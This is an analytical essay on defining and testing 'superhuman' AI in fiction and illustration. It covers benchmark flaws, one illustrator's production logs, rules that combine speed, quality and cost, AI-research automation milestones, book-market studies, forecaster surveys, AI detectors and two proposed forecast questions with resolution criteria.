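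There are good reasons to distrust the exact scores. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave one prize-winning advertisement 65 points and ArtArk's version 87, so its judgments can differ sharply from a jury's. It also received only the first picture on each winner's page, which might be a detail of a larger work. The code for *DesignTaste* is in an online account under ArtArk's name, which suggests that somebody involved had a stake in the top-scoring model. Across the main set of 303 briefs, ArtArk narrowly beats the winners when originality counts for 30% of the total, but the winners come out ahead if that weight rises above about 36%.

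The test didn't allow questions or changes, though both are normal in commissioned work. Clients often leave details out of a brief. For *MAIA* (2026), a project on helping people write better art commissions, three professional concept artists rated 16 briefs partly on whether they could start work without asking for more information. If a brief leaves out the time of day, an illustrator can ask about it, but an image model will usually pick one. A fair test would allow questions from both and count the time the client spends answering.

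### The same girl on every page

Illustrations in a series must also be consistent with each other, which no single picture can test. The instructions to judges in *CANVAS* (2026), which describes a system for drawing storyboards, divide consistency into characters, props and backgrounds. A character may change clothes only if the story mentions it. If the story returns to a room, the windows and furniture should be where they were before.

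Measuring consistency alone would reward dull books. A girl who stands facing the reader on all 12 pages is perfectly consistent, but those pictures can't show her hiding from a fox. *Story2Board* (2025) reports that an image model called Flux scored unusually well for keeping characters the same because it drew them in almost the same pose in every panel. Flux also followed the prompts poorly. The researchers therefore added a measure of how much a character's size, position and pose vary.

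Keeping a character recognisable as she moves about is still difficult for some methods. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) compared three versions of a research system on five-picture stories. In the hardest story, the character's appearance drifted with all three. Leading commercial models may well do better, since all three versions build on an older system.

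Evaluators were much happier with the pictures in *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), which covers 21 illustrated stories for autistic children. Of the six qualities they rated, how well each picture matched its text got the lowest average. In a story about a zoo, for example, the text mentions lions roaring from far away but the picture shows none, which the researchers counted as a mismatch. A good illustrator might have left the lions out on purpose to let the child imagine them, although that could be the wrong choice for a story meant to prepare an autistic child for a real visit.

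Test books also tend to be short. The examples in *Why Settle for One?* (2025), a benchmark for sets of pictures, include picture books of four and five pages. If each picture independently had a 95% chance of matching the rest, all five pictures in a short test would match 77% of the time, but all 12 in a longer book would match only 54%.

### One real picture book

*Beyond Generation* (Kawa, 2026) records what it takes to turn AI pictures into a publishable book. Cosei Kawa, a professional illustrator and academic in Japan, compares two picture books with 15 illustrations each, one drawn by hand and published in 2020 and one made with Midjourney.

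The main drawing stage took 1.2 hours instead of 1,203.6, making it about 1,000 times faster. Kawa then spent 235 hours retouching the results, including 72 hours making the style uniform across pages, 61 repairing continuity between scenes, and 44 adjusting faces and expressions. Removing stray errors and evening out the texture, the repairs people often associate with AI pictures, took only 12 hours.

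The hand-drawn book also needed about 603 hours of finishing, so drawing and finishing together fell from about 1,807 hours to 237, a speed-up of 7.6. For the whole project, including the story and layout, the speed-up was 6.8.

These figures come from one person's logs of two different books, six years apart. They leave out the time spent building the software, which used about 200 of Kawa's earlier pictures as a style guide. A publisher without an illustrator's back catalogue might need more retouching, or might accept a less distinctive style and need less. Nobody compared the two books blind, so the evidence that they are equally good is mainly Kawa's own judgement. That judgement still carries some weight, because Kawa is a professional whose name had to go on the result, and who found that the raw pictures often lacked emotion, atmosphere and a consistent style.

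### Twelve pictures

A simpler example, with illustrative figures, shows how quickly repairs can come to take up most of the time. Suppose a publisher wants a picture book with 12 images, and an illustrator would need 20 hours for each, or 240 hours in total. Twenty hours per image is between the 3.2 hours Tomlinson and colleagues estimated for an ordinary illustration and the 80 hours Kawa spent drawing each picture by hand.

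The AI generates each image in one minute, so all 12 take 12 minutes. Counting only generation time, it is 1,200 times faster than the illustrator. Someone also spends 15 minutes per image writing prompts and choosing among the results, which adds three hours. If an image doesn't match the others, an illustrator spends six hours repainting it.

| Share of images redone | Images redone | Generation | Prompting and choosing | Repainting | Total | Speed-up |
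|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 hours | 3 hours | 0 hours | 3.2 hours | 75 |
| A quarter | 3 | 0.2 hours | 3 hours | 18 hours | 21.2 hours | 11 |
| Half | 6 | 0.2 hours | 3 hours | 36 hours | 39.2 hours | 6 |
| All | 12 | 0.2 hours | 3 hours | 72 hours | 75.2 hours | 3 |

As with novels, a faster model would save little time. When a quarter of the images need repainting, generation takes 12 minutes out of 21 hours.

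The result is very different if the operator can fix a bad image by generating it again. If a quarter of all attempts fail at random, 12 good images take 16 attempts on average, or about 4.3 hours including prompting and choosing, which gives a speed-up of 56. But failures may not be random. If the model can't draw the girl and the fox tangled together in a net, it may fail at that page 50 times in a row, and the publisher will still need the illustrator.

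Then the publisher decides that the girl's coat, which appears in all 12 images, should be red. An illustrator working on digital files might recolour it in an hour per image, or 12 hours in total. A model that can change only the coat would need about three hours. But if the model redraws each scene from scratch and a quarter of the new images again fail to match, the change takes another 21.2 hours, and the publisher would do better to pay the illustrator.

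## Combining speed, quality and cost in one definition

A publisher choosing between an AI and a person can compare how long each takes, how good the work is and what it costs. If one is better on all three measures, the choice is easy. More often, the AI is faster and cheaper but the person does better work. Whether the AI counts as superhuman then depends on how the definition combines the three measures.

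Suppose an AI drafts a crime novel in under an hour, and an editor spends 20 hours planning, reading and revising it. The publisher gets the finished book three days after sending the brief and pays about $1,000, nearly all of it for the editor's time at $50 an hour. A novelist working from the same brief takes 1,000 hours over six months and charges $25,000. In a blind comparison, readers choose the AI's novel 40% of the time.

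### Four rules for one novel

The simplest rule is to set a minimum quality and then compare speed. The publisher decides how good a novel has to be, rejects any that fall short and compares speed only among the rest. If winning 40% of comparisons is good enough, the AI passes and is about 48 times faster than the novelist, but if the minimum is 50%, it fails regardless of speed. With 100 readers, a result of 40% is compatible with a true win rate of about 30% to 50%, so sampling error alone could change the verdict. The rule also gives no credit for quality above the minimum, so developers have no reason to aim higher.

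A stricter rule requires the AI to beat humans on speed, quality and cost at once, so it often produces no winner. If an AI writes a novel faster and more cheaply than a novelist, but readers prefer the novelist's book, neither beats the other. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to decide how many dollars a better ending is worth, so an AI that passes is superhuman however much weight a buyer gives to each measure.

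Another approach is to give the AI and the human the same time or budget and compare the quality of their work, but the result depends on whether that limit is based on what the AI needs or what the human needs. In three days, a novelist who drafts 1,000 words an hour writes about 24,000 words, so the AI wins because it has a complete book. But if both have six months, the novelist finishes too, and the AI wins only if it can use the extra time to improve its draft.

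Software research provides a real example of this effect. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. The median person scored 0.12 with two hours per task and 0.66 with eight. The best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6, far above the two-hour human score and slightly below the eight-hour score.

Equal cost has a similar problem. At $25 an hour, $1,000 buys 40 hours of the novelist's time, which isn't enough to write a novel. But $25,000 would pay for 500 hours of editing on the AI's draft, and the result might well beat the novelist's book. The editor would then be working half as many hours as the novelist, so the rule has to state what the money may buy. For RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic limit the AI to the computing that a person's wages for the same task would buy.

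The last rule is a replacement test, in which the buyer chooses whether to give up the novelists or the AI. A romance publisher that needs a cheap new title every week might keep the AI, while a literary imprint would probably keep its novelists. The buyer can weigh speed, quality and cost without putting a number on any of them.

The answer also depends on things that have little to do with how well the AI writes. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) points out that the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has contributed enough of the expression. A publisher might therefore keep its novelists just to stop rivals from copying its books.

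| Rule | Is the AI superhuman? |
|---|---|
| Speed, with a bar at a 40% win rate | Yes |
| Speed, with a bar at a 50% win rate | No |
| Better on every measure | No |
| Better quality in three days | Yes |
| Better quality in six months | Only if months of revision improve its draft |
| Better quality for $1,000 | Yes |
| Better quality for $25,000 | Possibly, if the money can pay for editing |
| Replacement, romance publisher | Possibly |
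| Replacement, literary imprint | Probably not |

The quality bar and speed test is probably the most useful of these for a claim about what a publisher can sell, provided the publisher sets the bar before seeing the results. Equal quality isn't enough to support the claim that an AI is a better novelist than people are, and winning on every measure is a more natural requirement.

### The superhuman coder

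The best-known definition that combines speed, quality and cost comes from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. Its forecasters wanted to predict when AI would take over the programming, a milestone they called the superhuman coder. The table applies Lifland and Jurkovic's definition to an imaginary AI company with 100 research engineers and a computing budget of $10 billion a year.

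| Part | Requirement | At this company |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Can do any coding task that the best engineer does, in any researcher's field | No task is left that only a person can code |
| Speed | On average, finishes tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer | A 160-hour task takes 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Number | 30 agents for every human research engineer | 3,000 agents |
| Cost | All the agents run on 5% of the computing budget | $500 million a year, or about $167,000 an agent |

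Together, the agents would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of the company's best engineer, for about $5,600 a year each. The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent that types 30 times faster but has to redo its work fails. An agent that types at human speed could pass if it tries far fewer approaches that don't work.

"On average" is open to interpretation. Suppose an agent is 33 times faster than an engineer on 90 tasks and three times faster on the other ten. Its average speed-up is exactly 30. But if each task takes the engineer one hour, the agent needs about six hours for all 100, which is only 16.5 times faster overall. If all other work has to wait for the ten slow tasks, they would affect the company much more than the average suggests.

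The 5% figure is roughly what the forecasters expected companies to be spending on automated research by then. Because it is a share of each company's computing budget, the same AI, with the same coding ability, can qualify at one company and fail at another. If our company's computing budget doubled, it could pay twice as much for each agent and the AI would still qualify. If the company dismissed half its engineers, it would need only half as many agents.

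Combining several requirements also delays the milestone until the last one is met. The forecasters separately estimated how long it would take to go from an AI with the necessary skill, at human cost and speed, to one that also met the cost and speed requirements. Lifland's median estimate was about seven months and Jurkovic's was about six. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the same project, estimated 13.5 months because it expected computing costs to fall more slowly, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*.

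Cost and speed are closely related, but they don't always improve together. A task's cost is the time it takes multiplied by the cost of running the AI for each second. If a task becomes 30 times cheaper while the cost per second stays the same, the AI must finish it 30 times faster. If the cost per second doubles, the AI must be 60 times faster to achieve the same saving. But in one set of comparisons that Lifland and Jurkovic discuss, developers had replaced large models with much cheaper ones. Costs fell 300-fold while speed rose only about 3.5-fold, which is little help to a buyer with a tight deadline.

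The definition leaves out deciding what to build. People still choose the experiments, and the AI writes the code to run them. The equivalent for a novel would be giving the AI the premise and judging only what it writes from it.

### The automated coder

The same forecasters later moved to a simpler milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff and keep the work going as fast as those coders would without any AI. Both definitions allow the AI to use 5% of the company's computing, but the superhuman coder must match at least 900 times the company's coding staff (30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster).

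AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the test of whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This replacement test is easier to picture than a ratio of agents to engineers. But no company stops using AI just to run the test, so someone has to estimate how fast the engineers would work without it.

Engineers can still be useful after AI passes the replacement test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much AI speeds up human coders. Kokotajlo put the speedup at about twofold in August 2026 and about 20-fold by the time AI passes the test. If so, a company using both people and AI would then code about 20 times as fast as one with only people. When AI first passes, people alone and AI alone are equally productive, so the company would also code about 20 times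 as fast as one with only AI. It would therefore have strong reason to keep its engineers, who may handle a few tasks that would otherwise hold up the AI.

In August, the three forecasters' median dates for the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November they had shortened their forecasts considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to research as a whole. An AI passes if a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. This is a higher standard because it compares AI with the world's best researchers instead of the company's current staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think an AI will probably meet it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

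### A superhuman novelist and an automated illustrator

Both milestones can be rewritten for creative work.

| | Modelled on the superhuman coder | Modelled on the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | On 5% of its budget, a publisher could run 30 copies for each of its novelists, each finishing novels as good as its best novelist's in a thirtieth of the time | The publisher would rather lose all its novelists than stop using AI to write |
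| Illustrator | On 5% of its budget, a studio could run 30 copies for each of its illustrators, each completing commissions as well as its best illustrator, including the client's changes, in a thirtieth of the time | The studio would rather lose all its illustrators than stop using AI to make pictures |

If the best novelist needs 1,000 hours to write a book, a superhuman novelist has about 33 hours. The crime novel took 21 hours, but the editor worked for 20 of them. A superhuman novelist would have to do that planning and revising itself, and make the book as good as the best novelist's.

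The requirement for 30 times as many copies makes less sense for novels than for code. A publisher with 50 novelists would need 1,500 copies. If its best novelist writes two books a year, each copy would write 60, and together they would write 90,000. An AI company might find a use for that much extra code, but no publisher could sell that many novels. Ten copies would produce 600 a year. A more sensible definition would require only enough copies to fill the publisher's list.

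For a picture book that takes the best illustrator 240 hours, the superhuman illustrator would have eight hours, including revisions. Midjourney gave Cosei Kawa a 7.6-fold speed-up in drawing and finishing a picture book, well short of the 30-fold speed-up this requires. It would also fail the replacement test, because a studio without illustrators would have nobody to retouch the pictures.

### Buying quality with speed

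A fast system can make up for weak drafts by writing a lot of them. If each draft independently has a chance p of reaching the quality bar, the chance that at least one of n drafts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 200, the chance of getting at least one good enough novel is 87%. A system that almost never writes a good enough novel can therefore produce one fairly reliably, as long as somebody can find it among the drafts. At $20 each, the 200 drafts cost $4,000.

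Finding the good one costs much more. Reading 200 novels at eight hours each takes 1,600 hours, longer than the novelist needs to write one. At $50 an hour, the reading alone costs $80,000. An editor who stops at the first good draft reads about 87 on average, which takes around 690 hours. That costs about $35,000, still more than the novelist's fee.

A quick first look helps a great deal. Suppose the editor spends half an hour on the opening of each draft, which is enough to discard 90% of the bad drafts and keep 90% of the good ones. About 22 drafts are left to read in full. The whole process takes roughly 270 hours, and the editor still has an 84% chance of finding a good draft. Including the drafts, it costs about $18,000, which is less than the novelist charges. But the first look would not catch a novel that becomes bad after a good opening.

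The editor also has to be very accurate, because good drafts are rare. Of 200 drafts, about two are good. An editor who recognises both but mistakes one bad draft in 50 for a good one will also accept about four bad drafts, so about two-thirds of the accepted drafts will be bad.

Selection works much better for code, where an automatic test can check thousands of attempts for almost nothing. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's usual tasks. Selection probably explains only part of this difference, because such checks also let a model correct its own mistakes as it works. Schwarz doubts that generating many attempts will help much with software that has no such tests. FutureSearch disagreed most with the other AI 2027 forecasters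 on this point, expecting AI to need 18.3 months to learn to work without outside feedback, while they expected 4.5.

Even if an editor always picks the best draft, each extra draft adds less than the one before. If the quality of drafts follows a normal curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 therefore only roughly doubles the gain. A system whose typical draft is four standard deviations below the required quality is unlikely to reach it by writing more drafts at any realistic speed.

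These figures all hold only if the drafts are independent, but stories by the same model tend to be very alike. Suppose the 200 drafts are 20 different novels, each in ten versions so similar that they all pass or all fail. The chance of at least one success then falls from 87% to 18%, although the editor still has 200 manuscripts to read.

It is worse if the drafts share a weakness. If the system can't write a good novel for nine crime briefs out of ten, and each draft for the tenth has a 10% chance of success, a draft still has a 1% chance averaged over all briefs. But 200 drafts of a brief picked at random, or even 2,000, have only about a 10% chance of including a good novel. Someone who had measured only the 1% average would expect 200 drafts to be almost enough.

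Supplying 200 different premises would make the drafts more varied, but at half an hour each it would add 100 hours to the editor's work.

### Three times as many books

A book market resembles best-of-n selection. Authors publish far more books than anyone can read, nobody knows in advance which will succeed, and readers pick the ones they like. AI lets authors publish more, so it might give readers better books even if most of the new ones are poor.

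Reimers and Waldfogel, two economists, tested this with English-language e-books on Amazon. They counted about 10 million new releases in 30 categories from 2020 to 2025 and took a random sample of about 331,000. They measured a book's quality by how many readers had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This treats quality as whatever leads people to buy a book, so a popular bad novel counts as better than an admired one that few people read. The number of ratings is also an imperfect guide to sales, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after release.

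For about 48,000 of the books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, an AI detector, and counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any of the preview. This misses books with human openings and later AI chapters. It could also miss prose from models trained on a single author's work, which Pangram rarely recognised in the imitation study.

Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in the early 2020s to more than 300,000 in late 2025. AI books made up 23% of releases in 2023 and 53% in 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases rose ninefold for travel books and threefold for romance, but only 1.3-fold for literature and fiction.

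Average quality fell, with AI books receiving about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. Most of this gap arose because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to adopt AI. But when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books still did about 29% worse in 2025. The gap had been wider in 2023, so the technology or the way authors used it was probably improving.

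Quality at a given rank can rise even while the average falls. If the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and their average quality stays the same, the 100th-best book moves from the top 10% to the top 5%, so it should be better than before. If average quality falls, whether the 100th-best book improves depends on how many more books there are and how much worse they are.

On Amazon, books ranked below the top 200 in each category and month got better as the number of releases grew, but books in the top 200 did not clearly improve. Below rank 600, a 10% increase in releases was associated with roughly 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank.

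Extra books might help the middle of the market more than the top. Suppose AI adds two books for every human one, with the same spread of quality but an average one standard deviation lower. The number of books at least one standard deviation above the human average would rise by 29%, while the number at least three standard deviations above it would rise by less than 5%. Most of the new books would be pleasant ones that somebody is glad to find, and very few would be great.

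Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get from new books beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The estimate ranges from 3% to 10% depending on how easily readers swap one book for another. AI books don't seem to have driven out established authors, who published more than before.

The market had more than twice as many new books in 2025 as in 2022, and the AI books made it slightly more valuable to readers than it would have been without them. These results describe a market in which people use AI. They aren't evidence that an AI system is a superhuman novelist, because the study doesn't identify which systems the writers used or how much of the work they did themselves, and readers selected among the books.

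The market would also have failed a replacement test in 2025, because readers would have lost more by giving up the human books than the AI books. In the economists' model, doubling the number of books less than doubles their value, because books compete with each other. Working backwards from their 7% figure gives the AI books alone about a third of the value to readers of the human books alone. Under the other assumptions about how readers swap books, the share ranges from about a fifth to three-fifths.

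## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Forecasters who agree on what would count as a superhuman novelist can still disagree about whether one exists. A forecast therefore needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the predicted event has happened. Researchers have been forecasting AI fiction since at least 2016, mostly without such rules, so it is hard to judge how accurate their forecasts have been.

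### From 2049 to 2030

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers on when AI could write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New ...". The 27 people who considered this task gave even odds by 2049, 33 years after the survey, but they were very unsure. Among those who had to name dates, the median answers were 10 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance.

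*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked the same question in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom considered each task. By then the date for even odds was about 2030. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait was less than half as long as in a 2022 survey, so the 2022 answer must have been around 2036 or later.

The change in the best-seller forecast is probably not just noise. Among people asked to name dates, the average wait fell by about six years between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.7 years. The 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year closer on average. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed researchers' minds about writing in particular. The best-seller forecast also went against the longer trend. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors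 on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that forecasts for 15 had moved later.

Some of the change in forecasts between surveys may come from different people answering. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was a follow-up that also asked about a best-selling novel. It recontacted the 2016 respondents but could match the answers of only 49.

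These forecasts are hard to score because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to try. If no lab ever tries to write a best seller, nobody can prove the forecast wrong. People disagreed even about milestones that labs had worked on. In 2023, those scoring the 2016 answers disputed whether ChatGPT could write a school essay that would earn high marks, and whether beating "the best" players of the computer game StarCraft meant beating professionals or the champion.

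A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a higher literary standard. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would. The institute later reworded its report.

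The scenario also combines great novels with new cures for cancer and AI that outcompetes any software engineer. A panelist who expects the novels in 2027 and the cures in 2035 might well reject it, so the 23% isn't a forecast about fiction. Unlike the older surveys, the panel can put a question to the same group again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel repeated a question from its opening round.

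### Every task or every occupation

In the surveys that included the question about best sellers, respondents also estimated when AI would overtake people at everything. Some estimated when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could meet that standard in every occupation.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
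|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A novelist's job consists of tasks such as plotting, revising and answering an editor's questions. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see why they would need another 69 years to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. In 2023, 39 of them named one in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media. Some people may have pictured machines actually replacing workers, although both questions asked only what would be feasible. Because the questions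 differed in several ways, the gap is good evidence that how a question is asked can shift the forecast date by decades, but not that any single phrase does.

A cleaner comparison kept the event the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Precise resolution criteria wouldn't remove this effect, because it comes from how people turn their beliefs into numbers. Anyone comparing a forecast from 2023 with one from 2028 should check that both sets of forecasters were asked for the same kind of number.

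### What sales measure

A best-seller list is an attractive basis for a forecast because somebody else publishes it every week, but it measures marketing and fame as well as quality. A famous thriller writer could get a weak AI-written book onto the list, while a better one by an unknown author sells 200 copies.

The New York Times bestseller list has traditionally not tracked e-books that only one retailer sells. This excludes e-books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, because authors who enrol a book there agree not to sell the e-book anywhere else. An AI novel could be very popular on Amazon without being eligible for the list.

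Some books containing AI text already sell very well. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the text through an AI detector and matched the books with Amazon sales records.

| Share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of top 5% by early sales |
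|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | About 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

Books in the last row rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the total by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. The top 5% is a ranking within the sample, not a published best-seller list, and a book that is 30% AI text may have a human plot and a human ending. Even so, these sales suggest that 2030 was, if anything, too late a date for AI fiction that could sell like a best seller, though they can't settle the forecast because nobody knows how much of the work people did.

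The AI share also depends on how much AI text a book must contain to count. It is 20% if more than a quarter of the book must be AI text, and 37% if any amount counts. Reimers and Waldfogel's figure of 53% for 2025 covers many more kinds of books and is based on short previews. A question about "AI-written books" that doesn't set a cut-off could resolve differently depending on which study its organisers consult.

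An AI-generated book could also become a best seller simply because so many are published. Holloway, in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output*, reports an estimate of about 150,000 AI-generated titles a month. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of reaching the best-seller list, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be 83%. A best seller produced this way would be a real commercial success, but weak evidence of the quality of a typical AI novel.

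Comparing AI books with the average human book would create a different problem, because the human average can fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025, even among books with no detected AI text. AI novels could therefore overtake the human average without getting any better.

### Prizes and hidden authors

Prize juries judge quality more directly than buyers do, but they can consider only the works people enter. If a prize bars AI-written work, a forecast that an AI-written novel will win it can be confirmed only if someone hides the AI's part and later admits it or gets caught.

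A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to establish this afterwards. Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and appeared in the magazine Granta. According to Mind Matters' *AI-Generated Stories, Books, and More*, many readers believed that AI had written much of it, and the article points to its overuse of mixed metaphors. This is weak evidence, since people wrote mixed metaphors long before chatbots existed. A writer may also pick up the habits of AI prose by reading it, a possibility Vauhini Vara raised in The Atlantic. Suspicion about style shouldn't be enough to resolve a forecast.

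The publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after an investigation. Its author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI herself. According to Mind Matters, she says an editor she hired for the earlier, self-published edition used it. If she is right, the question "Did the author use AI?" resolves no, but "Does the published text contain AI writing?" resolves yes.

Blind panels come closest to measuring quality because fame, marketing and entry rules don't affect their verdicts, though the results still depend on which judges and human works the organisers pick. They are also less practical than bestseller lists and prizes, which already exist, because someone has to pay for a panel to be held.

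### What a detector can settle

Detectors are useful for estimating how much AI text a market contains. If 20% of books contain AI text and a detector finds them all but also flags 1% of human books, the estimate will be 20.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. The same error rate can be a serious problem for a forecast about whether any AI book will reach a best-seller list, because one wrongly flagged human book could settle the question incorrectly.

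Suppose 500 novels reach the list in a year, and people wrote every one of them.

| Human novels the detector wrongly flags | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

If a question resolves yes when the first detector flags any best seller, it is almost certain to resolve yes even if AI wrote none of them. If AI wrote ten of the 500 and the detector flagged all ten, it would also flag about five novels written by humans, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

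Detectors also miss AI-written text. Pangram, the detector used for the Amazon figures, rarely flags prose by models trained on a single author's books, so a best seller by such a model could easily pass as human. Holloway also questions relying on Pangram after the Commonwealth dispute.

A detector's result therefore justifies asking an author for drafts and chat records, but not resolving a question. An author's own account is stronger evidence. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written entirely by ChatGPT. Some have sold no copies. Authors with successful books have much more to lose by being so open, and none of the books in the Amazon study included a statement about whether they contained AI text.

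### Two model questions

The two questions below depend on a supervised test in October 2028, because the safest way to know who wrote a book is to watch it being written. The answer to each is yes if an AI system produces better work than most of the professionals it competes against, within a time limit that no professional could meet.

| Term | Crime novel | Picture book |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write 20 novels of 70,000 to 90,000 words for adult crime readers, inventing each premise | Illustrate 20 texts with 12 pictures each, following the publisher's brief |
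| System | One publicly available system, which the organisers name on 1 September 2028 and set up the same way for every novel | One publicly available system, named and set up in the same way |
| Human contribution | None once the system has the brief, except restarting a crashed program without adding text. The organisers keep full logs | The publisher's art director may answer questions, request changes twice and choose among up to three versions each time, spending at most two hours per book. Nobody else may prompt, choose or retouch |
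| Limits | Seven days and $1,000 of computing per novel | 24 hours and $100 of computing per book, not counting time spent waiting for the art director |
| Human work | 20 unpublished novels by different authors, picked at random from those that ten publishers accepted in the past year, as the authors first delivered them | 20 finished but unpublished books by different illustrators, picked at random from those of ten publishers |
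| Proof of human work | Dated drafts and a signed statement that the author used no AI | Dated sketches and a signed statement that the illustrator used no AI |
| Judges | For each pair, 15 people who have read at least six crime novels in the past year. They read both books without authors' names and pick the better one | For each pair, five art directors from other publishers. They see the text, the brief and both sets of pictures without names, and pick the set they would print |
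| Resolves yes if | The AI wins at least 15 of the 20 pairs and more than half of all 300 choices | The AI wins at least 15 of the 20 pairs and more than half of all 100 choices |
| Automatic loss of a pair | The AI novel breaks a rule or copies 50 consecutive words from an existing book | The AI pictures break a rule or leave out a change the art director requested |
| Deadline | The system delivers by 31 October 2028 and the organisers publish results by 31 March 2029 | The same dates |
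| Resolves no or void | No if the organisers complete the test and the AI falls short. Void if they don't complete it by the deadline | The same rule |

The void rule keeps a lack of funding from counting as a lack of ability. Naming one system and holding one test prevents developers from retrying until they pass by luck.

The pass mark counts pairs won as well as individual choices because 300 readers can't make up for too few books. If the AI and human novels were equally likely to win each pair, the AI would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. This threshold also means that good systems can fail. A system that would beat 80% of such novels in the long run has an 80% chance of winning enough pairs, but one that would beat 70% has only a 42% chance. A yes would support the claim that the system writes better crime novels than most working novelists, but a random sample of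 20 is far too small to support the strict claim that it beats all of them.

The second condition rules out a result in which the AI wins most of the pairs with a minority of the votes. If the AI won 15 pairs by eight votes to seven and lost the other five by 13 to two, it would win three-quarters of the pairs with only 43% of the votes.

The readers would cost roughly $48,000, at about $160 for each comparison of two novels. Using manuscripts that publishers have already accepted avoids paying 20 novelists to write new ones. The copying rule covers only long passages, because shared phrases are too common to disqualify a book. Krass reports that in the top-selling books with substantial AI text, rare expressions found in existing books, such as a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water", made up 45% of the text.

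Suppose the system wins exactly 15 of the novel pairs and 55% of the votes, but the logs record that one of the winning novels stalled in chapter 30 and an operator restarted it by typing "continue, and remember that the sister is dead". Those eight words may have saved the plot of an 80,000-word book. The novel therefore loses its pair, the AI is left with 14 wins, and the question resolves no. This is harsh, but otherwise people would have to argue about how much the reminder helped when they already know the result.

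The picture-book system also wins exactly 15 pairs, with 58 of the 100 votes. For one of the winning books, it sent the art director three versions of a fox, and the director picked the least frightening. The novel question's rules would forbid a person from choosing the best of several attempts. But illustrators often show clients alternative sketches, and the picture-book rules allow up to three, so the question resolves yes. If one of the developer's employees had discarded 40 bad drawings of the fox before the director saw any, the book would lose its pair and the question would resolve no.

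## Which superhuman abilities make a system dangerous

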